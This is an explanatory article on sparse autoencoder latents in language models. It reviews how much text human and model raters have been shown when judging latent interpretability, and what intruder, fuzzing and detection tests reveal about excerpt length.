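# Context length and the human interpretability of sparse autoencoder latents

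## What does a person see when asked to interpret a latent?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and the model uses these vectors to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers want to know what the numbers represent, but reading them one at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons (a direction), and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

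A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each unit, together with its direction, is a latent, which many papers call a feature. A latent is zero on most tokens. To find out what it responds to, people read excerpts, which are short pieces of text around the tokens where it is above zero. How much text an excerpt needs depends on what the latent responds to, which the reader does not yet know.

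### From an activation vector to a latent

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$, with $d$ entries, into a longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries, one for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b$ come from training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

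$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. A latent's value on a token is called its activation. If only three latents have activations above zero on a token, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus those three latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

With more latents than entries in $x$, the network could get a perfect score by copying its input into the middle layer and out again, as Grindrod (2026) points out in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. Training therefore has to make activity costly. The older method minimises

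$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of all the activations, weighted by a constant $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues drop the second term and impose sparsity directly: their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Either way, very few latents are active at once. The largest autoencoder that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, has about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token.

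Neither training objective refers to concepts or words. Both reward accurate, sparse reconstruction, and training produces a numbered list of directions. Latent 31,164,353 of that largest autoencoder is now known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature because people read the text on which it fires and gave it that name. A name given this way can be wrong, and a latent may have no good name. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) therefore distinguishes a feature, which is a true but unknown property of the data, from a latent, which is a component of the SAE, and says the two coincide only in the ideal case. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which applied automated labelling to neurons before SAEs were common, also raises the possibility that a unit represents a concept for which humans have no word.

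### The page in front of the rater

A rater (a person who labels a latent or judges a label) works mainly from a list of excerpts. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 inputs that activate a latent most strongly, with deeper orange shading on tokens where the activation is higher. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the excerpts are short pieces of travel writing and film dialogue, cut without regard to sentence boundaries. One begins with "l", the end of a word whose beginning was cut off. The rater looks mostly at the shaded words, which here are enough to identify what the latent represents.

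Other latents are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) shows a latent labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". One excerpt is about toddlers, another about the flaws of software systems, and another about the corruption of churches since the Reformation. The excerpts share no single word, so a rater has to understand each passage to see what they have in common.

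Sorting examples by strength can mislead, because the strongest tend to be the clearest and the most alike. A latent that looks coherent in its top examples may respond to a mix of things at lower activations. The Golden Gate latent, for example, fires weakly on other bridges and on tourist attractions. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew examples from the whole range of activations, and many later studies sort the activating examples into ten equal groups, or deciles, and sample from each. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) takes half its examples from the top and half at random, because the top ones led the labelling model to describe the literal wording they shared.

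Some pages also list output words. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the language model uses to score possible next tokens gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, which is positive if the latent makes that token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts pages for individual latents, lists "Dashboard", "dashboards", "DASH" and close variants as the tokens promoted by latent 20,156 in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The suppressed tokens, with weights about a sixth as large, include "wine" and "Bitter" and look like noise. The latent is active on 0.003% of tokens. One language model labeled it "dashboard", while another gave it a narrower label, limited to dashboard interfaces and components in code. The output words don't show which label is better, so a rater would need to see the text around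 the word.

For some latents, the output list is more informative. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Neither list is complete. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent can also change which positions the next layer attends to, and this may not show up as recognisable words in either list.

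### Three lengths

"Context length" can mean at least three things in this literature, and papers do not always say which.

Model context length is the number of tokens the language model itself had read when the researchers recorded the activations. It limits the text a latent can respond to. Gao and colleagues ran all their experiments with 64 tokens of context, so none of their recorded activations can depend on a word more than 63 tokens back, even if a rater later sees more of the document.

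Excerpt length is the number of tokens shown to the rater, or to the explainer model, a language model that writes labels in a person's place. It is usually much shorter than the context in which activations are recorded. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations on batches of 256 tokens and cut 32-token excerpts from them. Their SAEs were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the shorter batches left more latents that never fired and so had no excerpts to show. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, 15% never fired over 10 million tokens of text in 256-token batches, compared with 5% in 1,024-token batches. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1% even with 256-token batches.

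The third length is that of the new excerpts researchers use to test a label. Some of these excerpts activate the latent and some do not. Suppose the label is "the word 'the' in writing about machine learning". If a test excerpt contains only the word "the" and three neutral words on either side, nobody can tell whether the label applies, even if it is exactly right. A low score can therefore result from test excerpts that are too short rather than from a problem with the label or the latent.

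Token counts mean little to most readers. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* equates 30 tokens with one or two sentences and 100 with a paragraph. On those estimates:

| Tokens | English words, roughly | About as much as |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | a short sentence |
| 32 | 24 | one or two sentences |
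| 64 | 48 | two-thirds of a paragraph |
| 256 | 192 | two and a half paragraphs |

These figures apply to ordinary English prose. In the model Bricken and colleagues studied, a single Arabic character often takes two tokens, so a 32-token excerpt of Arabic may contain only a few words.

### Why the text to the left matters most

The language models in question read from left to right. Information moves between positions in the text through an operation called attention, and a causal mask restricts it. *Attamba* (2024) gives the mechanism: the mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of exactly zero in the next step of the calculation. The activation vector at a given token therefore contains nothing about what follows. Since the SAE works on that vector alone, the activation of latent $i$ at position $k$ is a function of the tokens up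 to that point and no others:

$$z_i^{(k)} = g_i(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k)$$

An excerpt shows some of the tokens that could have caused the latent to fire, and usually some later ones. If it starts $a$ tokens before the activating token, the rater sees $a + 1$ of the possible causes and nothing earlier. A 32-token excerpt with the activating token in the middle therefore shows about 16 tokens that could have caused the firing, or roughly 12 words. In the excerpts of Paulo and colleagues, the activating token can be anywhere, so the number varies between examples, and an activating token at the start of an excerpt appears without any of the text that preceded it.

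Sometimes a person needs very little preceding text to see why a latent fires. Gao and colleagues recall a unit from earlier work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Its firing depends on the word before "stop", which any excerpt of reasonable length includes. At other times the evidence builds up over a longer stretch. The DNA latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which responds to strings of the letters A, T, C and G, may start firing only after the first few tokens of a sequence have established the pattern.

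Text to the right of the activating token cannot have caused the firing, but it can show what the latent helps predict. The same DNA latent also fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before any DNA letters appear. When Bricken and colleagues switched the latent off, the model got worse at predicting the letters that followed. A rater who saw only the text to the left would take it for a punctuation latent and miss its role in predicting DNA. Later text can also hint at what came before the excerpt, since both come from the same document. For example, a paragraph that goes on to discuss enzymes was probably already about biochemistry. This is only indirect evidence about the cause, and a rater who mistakes the later words for the trigger will write a wrong label.

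### Ways of measuring interpretability

In free labelling, the rater reads the excerpts and writes what the latent seems to respond to. This task is the closest to what researchers do in practice, but it doesn't produce a score by itself, and a fluent label may still be wrong.

The rubric of Bricken and colleagues scores an interpretation out of 14, based on the rater's confidence in it, how well it fits the activating tokens and the promoted output words, and how specific it is. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well a label fit one excerpt at a time, on a four-point scale from unrelated to the excerpt to accounting for its activating tokens.

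The remaining tasks have right answers. In simulation, the method from OpenAI's work on neurons, the scorer (usually a language model) receives a label and predicts the latent's activation on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Simulation needs a lot of computation, and Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less and require only yes-or-no answers.

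In one of these, detection, the scorer receives a label and a set of excerpts and says which excerpts activate the latent, but doesn't have to identify the activating token. The non-activating excerpts may be random text or hard negatives, which are chosen to resemble the activating ones, such as by containing the same word. A label that is too broad can still score well against random text. For example, "stop" would do well enough as a label for the "don't stop" unit unless the excerpts included "stop" without "don't" before it.

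In fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting is correct, given the label. A label that names the right word but omits the context the word must occur in can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, particularly when the word is common. A gap between the two scores is therefore one sign that a label has left out the context.

Intruder detection does not use a label. In the version described in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the reader sees five excerpts, four of which activate the latent and come from the same activation decile, and picks the odd one out. The intruder also has highlighted tokens, chosen at random, so the presence of highlighting doesn't identify it. A reader who guesses is right one time in five. The task suits latents whose pattern a person can recognise but would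 struggle to describe.

People and language models can both do all of these tasks, but models now do most of them because an SAE may have millions of latents. Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept a model's scores only to the extent that they agree with it. A person and a model may need different amounts of text to reach the same answer, so a finding about excerpt length for one may not hold for the other.

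## How much text have raters been shown?

Most studies that showed people latents did so to compare kinds of unit, such as latents with neurons or one SAE design with another. Excerpt length was part of the page layout, and few researchers discuss it. Some state the length, some publish displays or prompts from which a reader can count the tokens, and others do neither.

### Contractors labelling neurons

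In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 XL, and hired contractors to write and evaluate labels for comparison. OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, so anyone who sees a whole excerpt sees everything that could have made the neuron fire. In most later studies the excerpts came from longer text, so raters may not have seen everything that produced the activation.

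OpenAI found that even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. According to the course notes in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, language models were also worse than people at simulation. Both results are for neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. A person may fail to label such a neuron no matter how much text they see, so these results are weak evidence of how much text raters need to label a latent.

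### Nine tokens and one annotator

Bricken and colleagues compared the latents of a one-layer model with its neurons. The annotator, co-author Adam Jermyn, scored them blind. The display published with the paper shows four tokens on either side of the selected one, nine in all, or about seven English words. Jermyn probably saw nine tokens too, since the paper describes no separate layout for his page.

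The researchers divided the range from zero to each latent's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the latent and scored each interval separately against it. This took a lot of work, and he scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons.

The 14-point rubric gives up to 3 points for confidence, 5 for fit with the strongly activating tokens, 3 for fit with the promoted output words and 3 for specificity. An interpretation that loses points on output words can regain one point if the words that don't fit have clearly smaller weights than those that do.

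The median interval scored 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The paper treats any score above 8 as quite interpretable. Intervals with higher activations fit the interpretations better than those with lower ones.

A median score of 12 suggests that people can interpret latents from very little text, but the rubric would miss some of the errors that short excerpts cause. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, and the excerpts are all too short to show the subject. The annotator might write "the word 'the' in technical prose", which would fit every excerpt. He would lose at most the 3 points for specificity, and only if he suspected that his interpretation was too broad. Another 3 points depend on the output words, which don't change with excerpt length. The latents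 of a one-layer model are also probably simpler than those of a large model.

Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with Anthropic's model Claude, again using nine-token examples. To help Claude write labels, they included ten examples of the latent's top tokens in other contexts, such as "the" in text that isn't about machine learning. One of their controls, an SAE trained on a language model whose trained weights had been shuffled, shows how a test on short excerpts can mislead. Many of this SAE's latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", wherever it occurred. In the tests with Claude, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the real model's, because a label that names one word is easy to apply to nine tokens of text. Human raters scored the real model's latents higher, partly because the rubric included credit for sensible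 output words and the shuffled model had none.

### Ratings out of 100

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Circuits are small groups of latents that together produce a particular behaviour. The raters were recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they probably had more practice with this kind of material than most crowdworkers.

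The page began with the tokens on which the latent fired most strongly, listed without any surrounding text. Next came the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched the latent off, and then a series of excerpts with the activating tokens shaded blue. Raters wrote a description and rated the latent from 0 to 100 for interpretability and again for semantic complexity. The authors' description of the page does not include the length or number of the excerpts. The mean interpretability ratings were:

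| How the researchers chose the units | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Top 30 for subject–verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Top 30 for guessing a profession from a biography | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The means differ by up to 28.7 points across the three groups of latents, even though the raters and the page were the same for all three. The most likely reason is that some latents are easier to recognise. In the biography task, many of the latents detect gendered pronouns or names, and a few respond to words about nursing or academic work. A rater can often identify a latent for "she" from the list of top tokens without reading the excerpts.

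The descriptions were good enough to be useful. The researchers had trained a classifier on biographies in which each subject's gender revealed their profession, so it had learned to rely on gender. A person then read the latents in the circuit and picked out those unrelated to profession, and the researchers switched them off. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying professions rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of its answers that matched the subject's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. However, pronouns and names are among the easiest things to recognise in a short excerpt.

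Marks and colleagues also noticed that raters tended to describe a latent by topic, for example "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Longer excerpts might not prevent this mistake, and could make it worse by giving raters more evidence about the topic. Marks and colleagues suggest trying different instructions.

### Yes, maybe or no

Two studies by overlapping teams used a simpler scale. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared the Gated SAE, a new design, with the standard SAE. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE each came from. For each latent, they decided whether an explanation fit its behaviour, especially in its strongest examples, wrote down any explanation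 they found, and marked the latent as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable. They used McDougall's open-source SAE visualiser, but the description of the method does not give the excerpt length.

The researchers compared the designs by pairing ratings with the same rater, model, layer and position within the layer. They counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher than standard ones on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded only that gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones.

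Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, followed this set-up closely to compare JumpReLU SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs. For each design, they took SAEs at three sparsity levels from three layers of Gemma 2 9B and three positions within each layer, 81 SAEs in total. Each of five raters judged one latent from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. The raters saw summary information and examples from the whole range of activations, but the method section does not give the length or number of excerpts. They again answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", this time to whether the latent was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responds mainly to one thing, and added a short explanation if they had one. All three designs received similar ratings. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanies a large public set of SAEs, reproduces these ratings, so it does not count as a second study.

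Short excerpts could bias answers to the monosemanticity question in either direction. If a latent fires on "the" in several unrelated subjects, every excerpt highlights the same word, and the rater may answer "Yes" without noticing that the subjects differ. When a latent fires on one topic throughout a long document, each excerpt may highlight a different word, and a rater who sees too little text to recognize the topic may answer "No" even though the latent responds to one thing.

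### Three annotators and GPT-5-mini

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a training method intended to stop SAEs from spreading one concept over several latents, and they wanted GPT-5-mini to score the interpretability of the results. To check whether the model could stand in for human raters, they gave 30 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to three annotators recruited at their university, who had high-school-level English.

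For each latent, an annotator read activating examples, summarised the pattern in one sentence of at most 30 words, and then predicted which of 15 new excerpts would activate it. Each annotator made 450 predictions in total. The paper does not give an excerpt length, but the examples in its prompts have about ten tokens on either side of the most strongly activating token, or about 21 in all. The annotators saw the same samples as the models.

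The annotators' predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time on average. This measures agreement, and both could be wrong about the same latent. Agreement is also easy when the non-activating text is chosen at random. One of the printed tests uses a latent for round or circular shapes, and nine of its 15 excerpts contain neither "round" nor "circular" and are about subjects such as Facebook, stock traders and American football. For a latent like this one, 21 tokens are plenty. Each latent's scores from the annotators and from the model agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three annotators.

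Cutting text at a fixed width can fill part of an already short excerpt with text from an unrelated document. One excerpt in the same list starts with someone asking whether they have missed key information and ends with the eleventh round of a motor-racing season.

### Why short excerpts became usual

Reading time is one reason. The table below assumes 20 excerpts per page, three-quarters of a word per token, and a reading speed of 240 words a minute. Its last column is for 81 latents, the number each rater judged in the study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

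| Tokens per excerpt | Words on the page | Time per latent | Time for 81 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 135 | 34 seconds | 46 minutes |
| 32 | 480 | 2 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 64 | 960 | 4 minutes | 5 hours 24 minutes |
| 256 | 3,840 | 16 minutes | 21 hours 36 minutes |

Raters skim, so the real times are probably shorter, but they would still increase with excerpt length. Twenty excerpts of nine tokens fit on one screen, where a rater can compare the highlighted words at a glance. With 256 tokens each, the rater has to scroll and remember the earlier ones. If reading time is fixed, a researcher therefore has to choose between longer excerpts and more of them, and seeing many different examples also helps a rater find what they have in common.

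Automated labelling also costs money, and the number of predictions a simulation needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Bricken and colleagues had Claude make 540 predictions per latent, from 60 examples of nine tokens each. With 64-token examples, it would have made 3,840. They estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

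Cost is a weaker reason for short excerpts than it was in 2023, at least for automated labels, because newer methods are cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 at $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the model that writes the labels, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Even if the excerpts accounted for all of the $8,500, making them eight times as long would raise the total to $68,000, about a third of the earlier cost.

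Storage is probably a minor reason for keeping excerpts short. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, twenty excerpts per latent come to about 84 million tokens if each excerpt is 32 tokens long, and about 671 million if each is 256. A tool can avoid most of this storage by saving only the position of each activating token and looking up the surrounding text when someone opens the page.

Researchers also reuse methods that have worked before. Bricken and colleagues took their automated test from OpenAI's work on neurons. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe their human study as similar to that of Bricken and colleagues, and they took its set-up from the Gated SAE paper. Shared software makes such reuse even easier. Jin and colleagues ran their evaluation with the code of SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, and the prompts they print have the 21-token excerpts described above. The 32-token excerpts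 of Paulo and colleagues come from a pipeline that others can run through the open-source library delphi. Users can change the settings of these tools, so readers can't tell from a tool's name alone how much text the raters saw.

Despite this copying, the known or likely lengths range from 9 to 64 tokens. Paulo and Belrose's later test on people used 32.

### Comparing the ratings

Comparing these studies can't show the effect of excerpt length, because their results would differ even if the excerpts had been the same length. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, which used excerpts of about nine tokens, an author scored latents from a one-layer model on a rubric, and the median latent interval received 86% of the maximum score. Jin and colleagues used excerpts of about 21 tokens and reported 97.3%, but this is the rate at which students or staff at a university agreed with GPT-5-mini about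 a model with 2 billion parameters.

A simple model of the ratings shows why more studies of this kind would not help. Let $r_s$ be the average rating in study $s$ and $L_s$ its excerpt length, and suppose that

$$r_s = \alpha_s + \beta L_s$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of each extra token and $\alpha_s$ covers everything else about the study: the language model, the layer, the SAE, the choice of latents, the raters and the question. If each study uses only one length, any value of $\beta$ fits the results perfectly, because a different $\alpha_s$ can always make up the difference. The ratings are therefore compatible with a large benefit from longer excerpts, with no effect and with harm. And $\alpha_s$ can vary a great deal. In the study of Marks and colleagues, the choice of latents alone moved the mean by 28.7 points out of 100.

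To estimate $\beta$, researchers have to use two lengths within one study. The difference between the two average ratings is then $\beta(L_1 - L_2)$, and $\alpha_s$ drops out. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses a paired comparison of SAE designs within one study, and a study of length could copy most of its method. A rater who has seen the long excerpts for a latent cannot then judge the short ones afresh, so the researchers would have to assign lengths to raters or latents at random. They would also need a large sample. The Gated SAE comparison had 171 pairs of ratings, which were too few to clearly establish a difference of 0.13 on a two-point scale.

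The human studies differ in nearly every respect:

| Study | Units judged | Raters | Question | Excerpts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | Neurons, GPT-2 XL | Contractors | Write labels and evaluate them | 64 tokens in the recordings | People wrote better labels than GPT-4 |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | 162 latents and neurons, one-layer model | One author, blinded | 14-point rubric | 9 tokens in the published display | Median 12 for latent intervals, 0 for neurons |
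| Marks and colleagues (2024) | Latents and neurons, Pythia-70M | Members of the ARENA Slack channel | Interpretability from 0 to 100 | Length and number unreported | Mean 52.8 for random latents, 81.5 for those from the biography task |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) | 342 latents, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B | 5 and 7 raters, blinded | Interpretable: yes, maybe or no | Length and number unreported in the method | Gated SAEs at least comparable to standard ones |
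| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) | 405 ratings from 81 SAEs, Gemma 2 9B | 5 raters, blinded | Mostly monosemantic: yes, maybe or no | Length and number unreported in the method | Three SAE designs rated similarly |
| Jin and colleagues (2026) | 30 latents, Gemma 2 2B | 3 annotators from a university | Write a label, then predict which new excerpts activate the latent | Length unreported, about 21 tokens in the printed prompts; 15 test excerpts per latent | 97.3% agreement with GPT-5-mini |

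## How well do people do with 32 tokens?

Most of the studies described so far collected opinions about latents, often without stating the length of the excerpts. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test has right answers and uses excerpts of 32 tokens, or about 24 words. The results below come from the version they published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They are good evidence of what a practised reader can do with excerpts that short, but the paper's authors were the only people who took the test.

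### One trial

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each SAE has about 32,000 latents, and 32 of them are active on any one token. The human test covered 105 latents, about 26 per layer.

For each trial, the researchers chose a latent and one of its activation deciles at random. The rater saw five 32-token excerpts, four that activated the latent and one intruder that did not, and had to pick the intruder. The intruder came from text that activates some other latent, and it had about as many marked tokens as a typical activating excerpt. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

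The paper illustrates the idea with a latent for units of measurement. Suppose four excerpts include "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat", "2 g of sand" and "10 days since", with the units marked, and the fifth includes "The dog was walking in", with "dog" marked. A rater can pick the fifth without thinking of the phrase "units of measurement". Paulo and Belrose wanted this because they count a latent as interpretable if people can tell activating examples from non-activating ones, even if they can't describe the difference.

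The raters did not know which decile they were looking at, and the latents appeared in random order so that the same one would rarely come up several times in a row. The raters could still remember earlier trials, though. Each latent came up 10 to 20 times on average, with four activating excerpts each time, so a rater might have seen as many as 80 excerpts for a latent by its last trial. The language models that took the same test had no memory of earlier trials.

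### How often they found the intruder

The authors picked the right excerpt 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. In an earlier version with 56 latents, Paulo and Belrose reported an average of 65%.

Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses. If a rater recognises the pattern in a share $q$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy $A$ is

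$$A = q + \frac{1 - q}{5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{A - 0.2}{0.8}$$

By this formula, an accuracy of 64% means the rater recognised the pattern in 55% of trials, and 78% means about 73%. A latent with 30% accuracy was recognised in only one trial in eight. The formula assumes that a rater either recognises the pattern or guesses among all the excerpts, but a real rater can sometimes rule out two or three and guess among the rest.

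The scores for individual latents are rough. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. With ten trials, someone who guesses every time will score 30% or more about a third of the time, and a rater whose long-run accuracy on a latent is 40% will score below 30% about one time in six. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same test to a model of protein structure, with an automated judge. It uses 24 to 54 trials per latent and counts a latent as interpretable at 50% accuracy. Someone guessing would reach 50% accuracy at most once in a thousand attempts with 24 trials, but about 3% of the time with ten.

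The raters had designed the test themselves, and one of them, Gonçalo Paulo, had previously labelled latents by hand for EleutherAI. People without that practice would probably score lower. The language model is also very small by current standards, and latents in larger models may respond to more complicated things.

### Agreement between people and models

Both authors judged a smaller set of 40 latents, and their scores had a high correlation of 0.87. However, each latent had only three to five trials, and with 40 latents the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.93. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one author's and 0.69 with the other's. The interval for the lower figure is about 0.48 to 0.82, so chance may explain much of the difference between Claude's two correlations.

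Paulo and Belrose report a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between the human scores and Claude's on all 105 latents. This measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the latents, even if one scores higher overall. On a subset of 56 latents, the correlation with human scores was 0.80 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder 27% of the time, barely better than guessing, so it is a poor substitute for a person on this task.

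The stronger models agreed with each other more closely than with people. Scores from Claude and QwQ, for example, had a correlation of 0.90. Jin and colleagues also found correlations above 0.81 between scores from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In the intruder study, part of the reason is that the human took 10 to 20 trials per latent for this comparison, while the models took 100. Fewer trials make scores noisier, which lowers the correlation. Models may also make the same mistakes.

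The human scores were mostly higher than Claude's. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring, since it suggests that models are not succeeding through convoluted patterns that people can't see. But the people, unlike Claude, could learn about a latent from one trial to the next, so their higher scores don't show that a person needs less text than a model to recognise a latent.

### Judging a token or judging a passage

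Paulo and Belrose also compared the human intruder scores with two tests in which a model judges excerpts using a label. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing, where the model sees highlighted tokens, and 0.48 for detection, where it sees the passage without highlighting. With 105 latents, the 95% intervals are about 0.68 to 0.84 and 0.32 to 0.61, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fuzzing predicted the human scores about as well as having a model take the intruder test, which gave a correlation of 0.75.

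The highlighting is a likely reason. In fuzzing and the intruder test, the wrong excerpts have markers around randomly chosen tokens, so a reader can often answer from the marked words alone. In detection, the reader has to decide whether anything in the passage would activate the latent.

The two kinds of judgement gave very different results for one latent in Gemma 2 9B. The label from the automated pipeline of Paulo and colleagues describes verbs that connect a subject with further details about it, often in formal or descriptive writing. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Given a sentence about the software Magento with the words "is needed" marked, the scorer correctly accepted the marking. Without the markers, it wrongly predicted that the sentence would not activate the latent, and it accepted other sentences that contain similar verbs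 but don't activate it. The label describes the tokens well enough but doesn't adequately specify where they must occur to activate the latent.

An experiment with embedding models also suggests that the human scores depend heavily on the marked tokens. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, so similar passages have similar vectors. Paulo and Belrose used one to measure whether a latent's activating excerpts resemble each other more than they resemble other text. They suspected that the off-the-shelf model could not interpret the markers, in which case it would have compared whole passages. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42. After they trained it further on excerpts with marked tokens, that correlation rose to 0.78, while its correlation with detection fell from 0.60 to 0.52. The extra training also trained the model for the task itself, so the markers may not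 explain the whole rise.

If raters rely mainly on the marked tokens, an accuracy of 64% is weak evidence of how well they understood the context. For the latent that fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, four excerpts have "the" marked, and the intruder has, say, "wheat" and "during" marked. A rater will pick the intruder without noticing the subject of the other four, and would do just as well with excerpts of three tokens. If the intruder were a hard negative, such as an excerpt from a cookery article with "the" marked, the rater would have to work out the subject, and excerpt length would probably matter much more.

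Heap et al. (2026) conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores on automated tests don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything the language model learned.

Fuzzing scores are not always stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a model score latents on 32-token sequences, then rescore them with reworded labels. Consistent differences between latents accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores, compared with 82% and 93% for detection in the two language models they studied. Scores that unstable could not have a correlation of 0.77 with human judgement, so fuzzing must have been more stable in Paulo and Belrose's study, perhaps because they used 100 prompts per latent.

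### Labels and ratings from people

A person who can spot an intruder may still write a poor label. Paulo and colleagues had people label 100 latents and scored the labels in the same way as those written by models. The models wrote theirs from 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each. The median scores were:

| Who wrote the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
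| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Nobody (random labels) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The human labels did about as well as those from the two larger models on fuzzing and detection, and better on simulation, where the scorer predicts the activation of every token. The middle half of the human labels had simulation scores between 0.32 and 0.39, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude's. People may have been more exact about which tokens activate the latent, since this raises scores more on simulation than on the other tests.

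Equal scores don't show that 32 tokens were enough for either the person or the model. If the excerpts leave out the text that makes a latent fire, both will miss it and both labels will lose points. The scores also measure only part of what makes a label good. In 2024, EleutherAI compared model labels with labels Paulo wrote for 35 GPT-2 latents, and also found the two similar. But its researchers cautioned that people don't always write labels with fuzzing and detection in mind, and that the labels people like best may need other measures.

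Paulo and colleagues also collected human ratings of 81 labels on the four-point scale described earlier, using 700 excerpts, with at least five for each label. A label's average rating correlated at 0.69 with its fuzzing score, 0.60 with its simulation score and 0.59 with its detection score. Fuzzing again came closest to human judgement, but its lead was smaller than in the intruder study and, with 81 labels, could be due to chance.

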